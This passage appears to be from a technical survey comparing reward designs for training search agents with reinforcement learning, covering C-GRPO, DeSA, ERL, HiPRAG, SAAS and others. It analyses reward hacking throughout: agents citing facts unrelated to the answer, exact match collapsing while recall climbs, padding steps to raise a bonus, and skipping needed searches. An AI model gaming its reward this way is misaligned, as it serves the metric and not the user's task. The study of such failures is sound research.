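2. The pages that the response cites must support the fact.
3. A chain of other supported facts must connect it to the final answer.

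The rubric score is the share of facts that pass all three checks. It resembles document recall, but an extra search raises the score only if the agent cites the result and uses it in the response.

The table compares the 30-billion-parameter agents. The first four rows cover BrowseComp questions that all three agents answered correctly, which average 10.1 facts each. The last two rows give accuracy on the full BrowseComp benchmark.

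| | Imitation only | Outcome-only reward | Outcome and rubric reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Facts with everything named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Facts that cited pages also support | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Facts also connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Correct, limit of 64,000 tokens | 12.2% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Correct, limit of 128,000 tokens | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |

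After outcome-only training, the agent cited fewer pages and satisfied fewer rubrics than before, even on questions it answered correctly. Its accuracy rose under the token limit used in training but fell slightly at twice that limit, where a more thorough search would have helped. Averaged over four benchmarks at the doubled limit of 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 37.6% to 37.0% for the larger model and from 30.3% to 28.7% for the smaller one.

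### Rewarding evidence only for correct answers

The remedy, Citation-aware GRPO (C-GRPO), adds the rubric score to the reward, but only for correct answers:

reward = (1 − α) × outcome + α × outcome × (rubric score / highest rubric score in the group)

The outcome is 1 or 0, and α is 0.3. Suppose two rollouts answer correctly, with rubric scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and a third answers wrongly with a score of 0.8. Their rewards are 1, 0.85 and 0, whereas an outcome-only reward would score the first two equally. If every rollout in a group is correct, outcome-only GRPO provides no training signal for that question, but C-GRPO can still give a higher reward to rollouts with more evidence.

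With this reward, the number of tool calls rose after the initial decline. The token limit was the same in both cases, so it alone can't explain why searching declined under the outcome-only reward. At 128,000 tokens, C-GRPO's average accuracy was 43.0% for the larger model, 6 points above outcome-only training, and 36.6% for the smaller one, 8 points above.

Agents could also exploit the rubric score. Without the third check, they learned to find things that matched isolated facts but had nothing to do with the answer, and the 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, so an agent can't raise its score by citing everything it has seen. The score also depends on the judge model, and a manual review of 10 rollouts found that it had judged 95.1% of the facts correctly.

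When Zhang and colleagues also gave the rubric reward to wrong answers, the smaller agent did worse than with the outcome-only reward on all four benchmarks. On BrowseComp, it scored 13.3%, compared with 14.7%. They explain that some wrong answers received positive advantages in groups with few correct ones, so training reinforced them. The retrieval bonus that Jin and colleagues tested carries the same risk, since it rewards evidence only when the answer is wrong. C-GRPO avoids this risk but loses the bonus's intended benefit, because all the rewards are 0 when every rollout in a group fails, however good the searches were.

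## DeSA: recall first, the answer second

An agent trained on exact match gets a single score at the end of each rollout, and from that score it has to learn both how to search and how to turn the results into a short answer. DeSA (Decoupling Search-and-Answering) trains the two skills in sequence, first rewarding the agent for retrieving text that contains the answer and then for answering correctly. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, which also studies how agents search when exact match is their only reward.

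### Faulty searches under exact match

For that study, the team trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruct versions of Qwen2.5 on exact match with GRPO, closely following Search-R1. They then examined the agents' rollouts on Search-R1's seven test datasets and counted three faults:

- No search: The agent answers from memory.
- Duplicate queries: The agent sends the same query more than once in a rollout.
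- Invalid searches: The agent writes a search with broken markers, which the program can't run, or sends a query that is blank or contains only punctuation.

At least one fault occurred in 23.36% of the smaller model's rollouts. The paper's figures for the larger model imply a rate of about 11%. Rollouts with a fault did much worse on both recall, which here means the answer hit, and exact match:

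| In % | 3 billion, with a fault | 3 billion, without | 7 billion, with a fault | 7 billion, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 43.23 | 64.48 | 37.43 | 67.92 |
| Exact match | 19.78 | 52.04 | 17.40 | 56.90 |

For the smaller model, the two recall rates combine to 59.5%, which matches the paper's figure for all rollouts. The two exact-match rates combine to 44.5%, but the paper reports 36.0%, so the size of the exact-match gap is uncertain.

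Wang and colleagues conclude that exact match doesn't teach an agent to search well. But the gap only shows a correlation, and hard questions could cause both the faults and the low scores. An agent is more likely to repeat a query if its first search found nothing, and questions like that have low recall however the agent searches. Part of the recall gap also follows from the definition of recall, because a rollout without a search retrieves no text that could contain the answer. Comparing faulty and clean rollouts on the same question would remove the effect of difficulty, but the paper pools all the questions.

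Faults also occurred in only a minority of the rollouts that missed the answer, 33.3% with the smaller model and 19.58% with the larger one. In the rest, the agent sent valid, distinct queries and still found nothing useful. If the smaller agent's faulty rollouts had reached the recall of its clean ones, its overall recall would have risen by only five points, from 59.5% to 64.5%.

The paper doesn't report how often the untrained models made these mistakes, so training on exact match may have reduced them without eliminating them. This reward also doesn't always lead agents to skip the search. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on exact match with GRPO, and their agent searched on almost every question. They consider that a problem too, because the agent searched even when it could have answered from memory. (Yu Meng is an author of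 both papers.) Not searching is a fault only if the model doesn't know the answer, so a count of rollouts without a search doesn't measure how often the model was wrong to skip it.

### Training in two stages

In stage 1, the reward is the answer hit over all of the agent's searches, and the agent's final answer doesn't affect it. An agent that finds the Rutgers page and then says that Sang-Wook Cheong works in New York earns the full reward. Stage 2 continues from the stage 1 weights with exact match as the only reward, so the same rollout would earn 0.

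The rest of the setup is close to Search-R1's, including the training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the retriever and the limit of four turns. GRPO compares five rollouts per question.

Averaged over the seven datasets, DeSA scores 36.3% exact match with the smaller model, compared with 33.6% for Search-R1, and 41.8% with the larger one, compared with 39.6%. Wang and colleagues also followed the smaller model through both stages. (The exact-match rates below are higher than those averages, probably because they pool all the questions instead of giving each dataset equal weight.)

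| In % | Exact match only | DeSA after stage 1 | DeSA after stage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts with a fault | 23.36 | 14.60 | 6.96 |
| Recall | 59.50 | 62.55 | 64.50 |
| Exact match | 36.00 | 29.2 | 40.33 |

After stage 1, the agent already searched better than the one trained only on exact match, but it answered fewer questions correctly. Stage 2 raised exact match by 11 points. Recall rose another two points and the fault rate halved, although the reward no longer depended on retrieval. Almost half of the total reduction in faults came during training on exact match, the reward diagnosed as their cause.

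One possible explanation is that exact match can improve an agent's searches once the agent searches reasonably well. If most rollouts find nothing, most answers are wrong, and every reward in a group is often 0. After stage 1, more groups contain both right and wrong answers, so the update can favour the searches that led to right ones. Wang and colleagues describe the change as a shift from slightly exhaustive to more precise searching, but they don't report the number of searches per question.

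Fewer faults probably explain only part of the gain in recall. Even if avoiding a fault raised a rollout's recall by the full 21-point gap between faulty and clean rollouts, cutting the fault rate from 23.36% to 6.96% would add 3.5 points. DeSA gained 5, so the agent probably also wrote better queries.

### Exact match collapses while recall rises

Stage 1 has to be short. For about the first 50 training steps, exact match rose along with recall, even though the agent got no reward for correct answers. This is plausible, since an agent that retrieves more evidence will answer more questions correctly even if it gets no better at using that evidence. Then exact match fell abruptly while recall kept rising. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting the recall reward at the expense of correct answers.

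The reward makes such a collapse likely because it does nothing to preserve the model's ability to answer. Suppose three of five rollouts on the Cheong question retrieve a page that mentions New Jersey. One of them answers "New Jersey", one gives the answer in a long sentence that exact match would reject, and one never answers. All three get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.82, while the two that retrieved no such page get an advantage of −1.22. The update reinforces all three endings equally, so the model can drift away from short, exact answers. The KL penalty is as weak as in DeepRetrieval, so it does little to prevent this.

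The turn limit may even give the agent an incentive not to answer. In Search-R1, an answer uses one of the four turns. If that also holds here, an agent that never answers can search four times instead of three. With the 0.3 chance of success per search from the earlier example, the extra search raises its chance of at least one hit from 66% to 76%.

Wang and colleagues don't describe the rollouts after the collapse, so it is unclear whether the agent stopped answering, gave wrong answers, or gave right answers in the wrong form. It is also unclear how much of the later rise in recall reflects better retrieval. An agent can raise its answer-hit rate by writing guessed answers into its queries or by retrieving passages that happen to mention the answer. Either would also raise measured recall, which relies on the same string check. Comparing the retrieved passages with HotpotQA's gold documents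 could settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

If the recall was real, the agent did what the reward measured, and the mistake was training on that reward for too long. If much of the recall came from accidental matches, the agent was reward hacking in the strict sense.

The remedy is to track exact match during stage 1 and switch to stage 2 from the last checkpoint before it falls. The team tested this rule by starting stage 2 from checkpoints at 50, 100 and 200 steps. When stage 2 started after the collapse had begun, the agent needed much more training to recover its ability to answer, and training was less stable. The damage was at least partly reversible, but undoing it used training that could have improved the agent further.

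The best time to switch may be even earlier than step 50. The team saved checkpoints only every 50 steps, and the paper doesn't test a shorter first stage.

Stage 1's 50 steps are about 5% of the training if the paper's total of 1,005 steps covers both stages. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also rises over the first 28.5% of training, so it is still below a fifth of its full value at step 50 if this schedule starts with stage 1. If so, DeSA is mostly exact-match training with a brief introduction to searching, much like R1-Searcher. DeSA's first stage is longer, with about 25,600 questions if the batch size of 512 counts questions, compared with 350 in R1-Searcher's.

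### Mixing the two rewards

Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model in a single stage on an equal mix of the two rewards:

reward = 0.5 × answer hit + 0.5 × exact match

They also tried two other rewards for stage 1. One subtracts 0.2 from the answer hit if the rollout contains a fault such as a duplicate or invalid query. The other replaces the answer hit with the share of retrieved documents that contain the answer. The right-hand column leaves out Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but counts as much in the average as any other dataset.

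| Average exact match, in % | Seven datasets | Without Bamboogle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeSA | 36.3 | 36.6 |
| Stage 1 with the share of documents | 35.4 | 36.2 |
| Single stage with the mixed reward | 35.0 | 35.7 |
| Stage 1 with the penalty for faults | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| Search-R1, exact match only | 33.6 | 35.3 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the mixed reward's lower score to confusing optimization pressures. A rollout that finds the evidence but answers wrongly earns 0.5, the same as one that answers correctly without finding the evidence. But stage 1 of the two-stage method also rewards wrong answers, giving them the full reward if the rollout found the evidence, and stage 2 then has to correct the habit. Separate stages may work better because this conflict ends after stage 1 instead of lasting throughout training.

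The mixed reward still scored above Search-R1, so this experiment is not evidence that adding a recall reward to exact match hurts. The team tried only one weighting. Excluding Bamboogle also shrinks the two-stage version's lead from 1.3 points to 0.9.

Huang and colleagues tested a smaller weight in a more controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B in a single stage with this reward:

reward = F1 of the answer + 0.25 × answer hit

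Exact match averaged 41.29%, compared with 39.22% for a model trained on F1 alone with the same questions and training budget. At this weight, a fully correct answer always gets a higher reward than a completely wrong one, whatever the agent retrieved.

Huang and colleagues also checked how often the bonus changes which of two rollouts earns more. They took pairs of saved rollouts with different F1 scores on the same question and recalculated their rewards at several bonus weights. The rollout with the worse answer earned more in 1.49% of pairs at a weight of 0.25 and in 3.90% at a weight of 1. A weight of 1 corresponds to DeSA's equal mix, because GRPO ignores the overall scale of the rewards. Direct conflicts were uncommon even with equal weights, although these rollouts came from a different model and the answer reward was F1.

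Huang and colleagues did not train a two-stage version, so their result leaves open whether separate stages would have done better. But it does count against a general rule that recall and answer rewards must not be mixed. The earlier study by the developers of Search-R1 is some evidence for the rule, because a similar bonus lowered the score in three of four settings. That bonus applied only to wrong answers, whereas Huang and colleagues also apply theirs to right answers, so that a correct answer with evidence earns more than one without it.

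Lin and colleagues provide some indirect support for training in separate stages. Their agent, AdaSearch, first learns to answer questions with and without searching, and then learns to decide whether a question needs a search. Training both skills together lowered average exact match from 36.0% to 35.2% with Qwen2.5 and from 39.0% to 37.7% with a Llama model of the same size. However, AdaSearch's stages separate different skills from DeSA's, and both stages reward correct outputs instead of recall.

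### Rewarding the share of useful documents

Unlike a plain hit reward, the share of retrieved documents that contain the answer falls when the agent collects irrelevant text, but on multi-hop questions it also falls when the agent makes necessary searches. Suppose an agent first searches for Cheong and gets three passages that don't mention New Jersey. It then searches for Rutgers, and two of the three new passages mention the state. The reward is 2/6, or 0.33. An agent that guesses the answer and searches for "New Jersey universities" could get three passages that all mention the state and earn a reward of 1 without learning where Cheong works.

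The results fit this explanation. Replacing DeSA's usual reward with the share of documents changed scores by only −0.1 to +0.7 points on the three single-hop datasets, but lowered them by 0.5 to 4.1 points on all four multi-hop datasets.

### Why the penalty for faults may have hurt

After stage 1, the faults occurred in 5.09% of rollouts with the penalty and 14.60% without it. But after about 40 steps, recall during training fell behind that of the agent without the penalty, and the final score was 1.6 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the agent from maximizing recall.

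GRPO's normalization is one possible explanation for this. Suppose none of five rollouts finds the answer. Four search once and give up, while the fifth keeps trying and repeats a query. The first four earn 0 and the fifth earns −0.2, which gives advantages of 0.5 and −2.0. Without the penalty, all five would earn 0 and the question would not affect the update. The penalty therefore trains the model to give up early on its hardest questions rather than persist. As with SAGE's penalty for copying, a smaller penalty would give the same advantages in such a group.

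The penalty is less of a problem when some rollouts find the answer, because a hit with a duplicate query still scores 0.8, far more than a clean miss. The harm should therefore be greatest early in training and on hard questions, when groups without any hits are common. One way to avoid it would be to subtract the penalty only from rollouts that found the answer.

*SAAS* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in a method for reducing unnecessary searches. It first trains with a reward based only on the answer. Once validation performance stops improving, it adds a reward term that discourages needless searches and applies only if the answer is fully correct. *SAAS* delays this term because an agent that has not yet learned to use the search engine may respond to early penalties by avoiding searches it needs.

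Lin and colleagues saw this kind of avoidance with a harsher rule that subtracted 0.05 from a correct answer's reward for every search, faulty or not. Average exact match fell from 38.1% to 33.2%, and the agent often skipped searching on questions it couldn't answer from memory. Their rule applied only to correct answers, so limiting a penalty to successful rollouts is not enough to prevent avoidance if the penalty also covers useful searches.

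### DeSA against its baseline

The first four rows below show the scores from Wang and colleagues' main comparison. The last row is for Lin and colleagues' retrained 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1.

| Exact match, in % | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Musique | Bamboogle | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1, 3 billion | 39.7 | 56.5 | 39.1 | 33.1 | 31.0 | 12.4 | 23.2 | 33.6 |
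| DeSA, 3 billion | 37.5 | 57.5 | 39.7 | 35.2 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 34.7 | 36.3 |
| Search-R1, 7 billion | 42.9 | 62.3 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 34.6 | 16.1 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| DeSA, 7 billion | 46.8 | 63.1 | 44.0 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 19.7 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| Search-R1 retrained, 3 billion | 42.7 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 36.9 | 37.3 | 16.1 | 29.6 | 38.1 |

DeSA scored lower than Search-R1 on Natural Questions with the smaller model and on Bamboogle with the larger one, where the difference was a single question. The smaller model's gain of 11.5 points on Bamboogle is only about 14 questions, yet it accounts for 60% of that model's average improvement. Bamboogle has so few questions that chance alone could easily shift the difference between two agents by 6 points. Without it, the smaller model's average gain falls from 2.8 points to 1.3, while the larger model's rises from 2.2 to 2.7, so the evidence for DeSA is stronger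 with the larger model.

Wang and colleagues trained their own exact-match agents to study the faults, but the Search-R1 scores in their main comparison match those Jin and colleagues published for instruct models trained with GRPO. The two teams used the same retriever, training datasets and starting models, but may have trained for different lengths of time. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their 1,005 steps cover both stages or each stage separately. They also evaluated the last checkpoint before training collapsed, so the number of steps behind each score is unknown. The comparison of fault rates is sounder because its baseline appears to be Wang and colleagues' own.

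The paper reports one score per setting and no variation between training runs. Other choices, such as the training algorithm, can matter more than the reward. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 35.0% with GRPO and 43.1% with PPO, with exact match as the only reward in both cases. The PPO score is higher than DeSA's 41.8%.

The most serious doubt about the smaller model's gain comes from Lin and colleagues' baseline, which was trained on exact match alone and beat DeSA on every dataset except Bamboogle. Its average is 4.5 points above the published Search-R1 score, a larger gain than DeSA's. Lin and colleagues used a different training set, 8,192 questions balanced by difficulty, and picked the best checkpoint with a validation set. They didn't train a two-stage agent the same way, though one might do better still. It is therefore uncertain whether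 the recall stage improves on a well-trained outcome-only agent at this size.

Later papers have also compared their results with Search-R1's published 33.6%. *SE-Search* (2026), for example, reports 42.0% for a 3-billion-parameter agent trained on the same two datasets. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) instead retrained Search-R1 and three newer methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, and Search-R1 had the highest average of the four.

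## Rewards for new evidence and charges for needless searches

DeSA's recall stage gives every search in a rollout the same credit, including those that found nothing. Another approach is to score each search by the evidence it adds and subtract something if it was needless. Erasable Reinforcement Learning (ERL), which Wang, An and colleagues (2025) present in *ERASE TO IMPROVE*, does both. (This is a third team whose first author is called Wang.)

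In each round, the ERL agent comments on the latest results, writes an intermediate answer such as "Rutgers University", and sends the next query, which returns three passages. The training questions come from MuSiQue and take two to four steps to answer. The reward requires both gold documents and gold intermediate answers, so it needs more labels than DeSA's.

### Gain minus repetition

After each search, a program compares the results with every gold document using TF-IDF similarity, a score between 0 and 1 that measures how many words two texts share and gives rare words more weight. For each gold document, the program keeps the highest score from any search so far.

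gain = the sum, over the gold documents, of max(best similarity in this search − best similarity before it, 0) / number of gold documents

charge = results that an earlier search already returned / all results of this search

search reward = gain − charge

The question about Sang-Wook Cheong has two gold documents, his own page and the Rutgers page. The table shows a first search for his name and two possible second searches.

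| Search | Similarity to Cheong page | Similarity to Rutgers page | Gain | Charge | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: Cheong's name | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Second: the same query again | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Second: a query about Rutgers | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

The query about Rutgers is the right next search, and it finds the second gold document. Its reward is still slightly negative because one of its three results had already appeared in the first search.

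The charge is too large relative to the gains. The gains from all the searches in a rollout add up to at most 1, while the charge can reach 1 on every search. With four gold documents, finding one adds at most 0.25, which is less than the 0.33 charged for a single repeated result. Follow-up queries on a related subject often return a passage the agent has already seen, so the charge penalizes searches that multi-hop questions require. Multiplying the charge by 0.2 would solve this. The exact repeat would still lose 0.2 points, but the query about Rutgers would earn 0.23.

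The penalty also applies only to repetition, so a search on an unrelated topic that returns three new passages is not penalized. It may even earn a small reward, because texts on different subjects share some words. The first search got 0.10 of its 0.55 points because its passages weakly resembled the Rutgers page, which it had not found.

### Deleting searches that score too low

A reward of −0.03 may not make a search less likely, because ERL trains with PPO, which also credits an action for later rewards, and a correct final answer is worth 1 point. ERL also uses the search reward to decide which searches to redo during training. If a search scores at or below a threshold, the program deletes the query and its results, and the agent tries again from the same point. The query about Rutgers and the page it found would be deleted.

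Wang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20 for searches after the first. The two lowest, 0.05 and 0.10, worked best, and performance dropped sharply at 0.20. They attribute the drop to the agent no longer having enough information to reason with. The formula is consistent with this explanation, because with four gold documents, a search that finds one of them must raise that document's similarity by more than 0.8 to pass a threshold of 0.20, even if none of the search's results are repeats.

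ERL still scores well, averaging 37.3% exact match on four multi-hop datasets with a 3-billion-parameter base model, compared with 21.0% for PPO with an outcome-only reward. A version that appears to keep the step rewards but never deletes anything averages 30.6%, so both the step rewards and the deletions seem to help. Deleting only the low-scoring later searches raises this to 34.2%, and deleting only wrong intermediate answers raises it to 35.8%. But no experiment removes the penalty for repeated results, so it is unclear whether the penalty contributed to these gains or reduced them.

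StepSearch (2025), an earlier method from the same team, also rewards information gain, penalizes redundancy and trains with PPO, but it has no deletion step. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, its 3-billion-parameter base model averages 29.4%, close to ERL without deletion.

### Crediting the first search that finds a fact

A repeated search can also lose credit without an explicit penalty. In *EG-GRPO*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) train agents with 4 and 30 billion parameters to search the live web. They build each of their 2,316 artificial training questions from a chain of facts, which then serve as labels. One question asks which journal published a writer's research on African literature, and identifies the continent through a concert tour. Its seven facts include that the tour visited Africa and that it ended in 2012.

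After each rollout, a judge model finds the first result that supports each fact. The step that retrieved this result earns 1/7 of a point, and later steps earn nothing for finding the same fact. The program then calculates each step's return by adding its own reward to all later rewards, each reduced by 5% for every step of delay. It compares this return with those of other steps that started from the same set of known facts.

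Suppose two rollouts have found the same two facts. The first rollout's next search finds three more, so its return is 3/7, or 0.43. The second rollout repeats an old search and finds the same three facts one step later. The repeat has a return of 0.95 × 0.43 = 0.41, and the search after it has a return of 0.43. Comparing these three steps gives the repeat an advantage of −1.41 and each useful search an advantage of 0.71. The method adds half of this step advantage to the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer. Unlike ERL, it does not penalize a search that finds new facts if some of its results are familiar.

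Few rollouts find exactly the same facts, so when a group is too small, the program compares steps that started with the same number of known facts. If that group is also too small, it uses all the steps for the question.

During training with plain GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter agent's tool calls fell sharply, and its evidence coverage (the share of facts found) did not rise consistently. With EG-GRPO, tool calls fell more gradually and coverage rose steadily. The outcome reward was similar in both runs, with EG-GRPO sometimes slightly ahead later in training. Luo and colleagues suggest that plain GRPO led the agent to stop searching too early, which resembles the shortcuts that the C-GRPO paper reports under an outcome-only reward.

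Because EG-GRPO rewards coverage directly, the test results are better evidence for the method than the rise in coverage. With EG-GRPO, the smaller agent's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 5.0 points higher than with plain GRPO, and the larger agent's was 3.6 points higher. The gains over C-GRPO, which scores the evidence for the rollout as a whole, were 3.7 and 1.8 points. Almost half of the smaller agent's gain over plain GRPO came from one benchmark, GAIA.

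Weighting evidence too heavily reduced the benefit. When the step advantage had full weight instead of half, the smaller agent's average gain fell from 5.0 to 2.4 points. A correct answer did not require complete coverage. In a sample of rollouts on 320 training questions, median coverage was 42% for correct answers and 26% for wrong ones.

### Searching for facts the model already knows

Some searches are needless because the model could have answered from memory. ERL's charge misses these, since the passages are new to the rollout even if the facts are not new to the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HIPRAG*, test for this directly. Their agent writes its reasoning as a series of marked steps, each with or without a search, and two judge models check them:

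- **Steps with a search:** The program gives the query to the agent's own model as a separate question, without any search results. If the answer agrees with the conclusion the agent drew from its search, the search counts as needless.
- **Steps without a search:** If the reasoning or conclusion is wrong, the step counts as a missed search, because the agent should have looked the fact up.

The third search in the Search-R1 example about Britney Spears would count as needless here, provided the model knows which state McComb is in.

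This test misses the searches that ERL penalizes. If an agent repeats a query about something the model does not know, the model's answer from memory will differ from the agent's conclusion, so the test counts the repeated search as necessary. The test can also flag a needed search as unnecessary. If the results are useless and the agent guesses wrong, the model may make the same guess without them, and the two answers will match.

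HiPRAG deducts nothing for a needless search. It withholds part of a bonus that only correct answers in the right format can earn:

reward = 1 + 0.4 × (steps that are neither needless nor missed searches / all steps)

A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2. A correct one with four steps earns 1.4 if all four are good and 1.3 if one is a needless search. Every correct answer in the right format earns far more than a wrong one. However, the bonus depends on the proportion of good steps, so an agent could raise its reward from 1.3 to 1.35 by adding four easy steps that state well-known facts.

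The paper's main claim is that needless searches fell from over 27% of searches to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from an earlier paper's agents. Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO and no bonus, which is a fairer comparison. That agent's rate of needless searches was 5.2%, and the bonus lowered it to 4.3% according to the results table, or 2.3% according to the text. Missed searches fell from 43.3% to 32.6% of the steps without a search. Accuracy, measured by cover exact match, rose from 61.2% to 67.2%.

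Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from fewer missed searches. Wu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, using each half of the bonus separately:

| In % | Correct answers | Needless searches | Missed searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Bonus for avoiding needless searches | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Bonus for avoiding missed searches | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
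| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Rewarding the agent only for avoiding needless searches made it more likely to skip searches it needed, and accuracy fell slightly. Rewarding it only for making the searches it needed raised accuracy by 4 points and increased needless searches by half a point.

### Charging only for searches beyond what a question needs

*SAAS* decides whether a search was needless from the model's current performance on the same question. For each training question, the model makes four attempts without a search engine and four with one. There are three possible cases:

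- If at least two attempts without search are correct, the question does not need a search, and every search costs 0.05.
- If no attempt without search is correct but at least one with search is, the question needs a search. The program finds the correct attempt with the fewest searches and charges 0.05 for each search beyond that number.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

The reward is the answer's F1 minus a penalty for needless searches, which applies only if F1 is 1. Suppose no attempt on the Cheong question succeeds without search. With search, three attempts correctly answer "New Jersey" after two, three and five searches, and receive rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0.85. A fourth answers "New York" after one search and receives 0.5.

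Because the penalty applies only to correct answers, the model can't increase its reward on a failed attempt by giving up sooner, as it could under DeSA's penalty for faulty searches. But an inexact answer can earn slightly more than a perfect one. Adding one extra word to a correct five-word answer gives an F1 of 0.91 and avoids the penalty, while a perfect answer with two penalized searches earns 0.90.

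Accuracy fell slightly compared with plain GRPO trained on F1, while the number of searches fell by 43% to 67%:

| | Searches per question, GRPO | Searches per question, SAAS | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SAAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.26 | 1.13 | 46.5% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.94 | 0.97 | 50.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.21 | 1.25 | 53.6% | 52.8% |

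Accuracy fell more on multi-hop questions than the averages show. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, it fell by only 0.3 points on the three single-hop datasets. On HotpotQA, it fell from 57.6% to 53.6% as searches dropped from 3.02 to 0.96 per question. HotpotQA questions require information from two pages, so an average of less than one search suggests that the agent often stopped too early.

Lucky guesses may be part of the cause. If one attempt on the Cheong question finds only his page and guesses the state correctly, the minimum becomes one search. An attempt that looks up both pages then loses 0.05 points for checking the fact that the first attempt guessed.

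Delaying the charge also improved accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter agent scored 45.8% with the delay and 40.9% when the charge applied from the beginning. Lin and colleagues' flat charge for every search lowered the AdaSearch agent's accuracy by a similar amount.

### How often agents search needlessly

*SAAS* also compares several 7-billion-parameter agents on the same seven datasets. The fourth column shows the rate of needless searching on questions the model can answer from memory, and the last column shows the share of searches that were redundant.

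| | Searches per question | Accuracy | Searching despite knowing the answer | Redundant searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 2.94 | 50.2% | 100.0% | 15.4% |
| HiPRAG | 2.19 | 49.8% | 100.0% | 19.5% |
| StepSearch | 1.69 | 47.6% | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| Search-R1 | 1.25 | 42.9% | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| SAAS | 0.97 | 48.7% | 45.9% | 6.3% |

Every agent except SAAS searched on most or all of the questions it could have answered from memory. StepSearch did so despite its penalty for redundancy, and it had the highest share of redundant searches. Such a penalty has no effect on a first search for a known fact, because there are no earlier results to repeat.

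HiPRAG's over-querying rate of 100% differs from the 4.3% that Wu and colleagues report because the two figures measure different things. Wu and colleagues test whether the model could have answered each individual query without searching, while *SAAS* tests whether it could have answered the user's question without searching. A rate of over-querying is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

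Among the first four agents in the table, those that searched more also answered more questions correctly. This does not prove that the extra searches helped, since the agents differ in their training. But it fits the results for SAAS, which searched less than plain GRPO and was somewhat less accurate.

### Paying an agent to search more

*LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) instead adds a bonus for searching. They argue that a sensible query can still miss a document that uses a different name or combination of keywords. The agent can't tell whether its idea was wrong or only its wording, so it needs to try several wordings. Their 9-billion-parameter agent can search the web, read pages and PDF files, and run Python code, all of which count as tool calls.

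answer reward = 0.9 × grade of the answer (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1)

bonus = answer reward × min(0.005 × tool calls, 0.15)

A fully correct answer earns 0.945 after 10 calls and 0.99 after 20, before any other penalties. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls. A wrong answer earns nothing, however many calls the agent makes, and the bonus is too small to lift an answer above one with a higher grade.

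On easy questions, however, the bonus encourages unnecessary calls. The training algorithm compares the rewards of 16 rollouts for the same question, much as GRPO does. If all 16 answer correctly, those with more calls, up to the limit of 30, get higher advantages, even if one search would have been enough. A separate penalty of 0.05 for each detected repetition discourages the simplest way of adding calls. For a fully correct answer, one repetition cancels the bonus from about 11 calls.

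The trained agent improved on its starting model on all three benchmarks, from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, from 32.0% to 35.9% on WebWalkerQA and from 36.4% to 38.5% on BrowseComp-ZH. But Nong and colleagues never trained a version without the bonus, so the bonus's contribution is unknown. The average number of tool calls rose from 29.5 to 54.9 when the agent kept only its five latest results in full. Both versions had the bonus, and it gives no incentive to go beyond 30 calls, so the increase came from the way the agent managed its context.

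Even with this arrangement, long searches risk losing evidence, because the agent must write down what matters before old results are deleted. Nong and colleagues examined 55 rollouts in which a deleted result contained evidence for the answer. The agent had recorded the evidence in its reasoning in all 23 rollouts with up to 40 calls, but in only 21 of the 32 longer ones.

### Why one fixed charge cannot suit every question

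An outcome-only reward can lead to too much or too little searching, depending on the task. On short factual questions, an extra search rarely does harm and sometimes helps. In the *SAAS* experiments, rollouts without a search had almost disappeared after 50 training steps, and the share of redundant searches rose towards 50% during training.

Each tool call in a long web search uses context, and a rollout that runs out of it may end without an answer. When Nong and colleagues halved their agent's context limit to 64,000 tokens, tool calls fell sharply during training, and only 67% of test rollouts ended with a valid answer.

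A charge for each search reduces the first problem but worsens the second. Suppose each search on a difficult question has a 2% chance of finding the key document. Fifty searches would find it 64% of the time, but a charge of 0.05 per search would deduct 2.5 points, while a correct answer earns only 1. The agent would maximize its expected reward by not searching at all. Searching would raise the expected reward only if the charge were below 0.02. Three unnecessary searches on an easy question would then deduct less than 0.06 points. Under GRPO, that difference matters when every rollout is correct but has little effect when some answers are wrong.

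The right penalty for searching also changes as the model learns. In the *SAAS* experiments, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A fixed penalty produced lower accuracy than the outcome-only reward, and training collapsed around step 250 as the agent stopped making searches it needed. When SAAS used labels from the untrained model to decide which questions needed a search, accuracy was 42.8%, 3 points lower than with labels updated during training.

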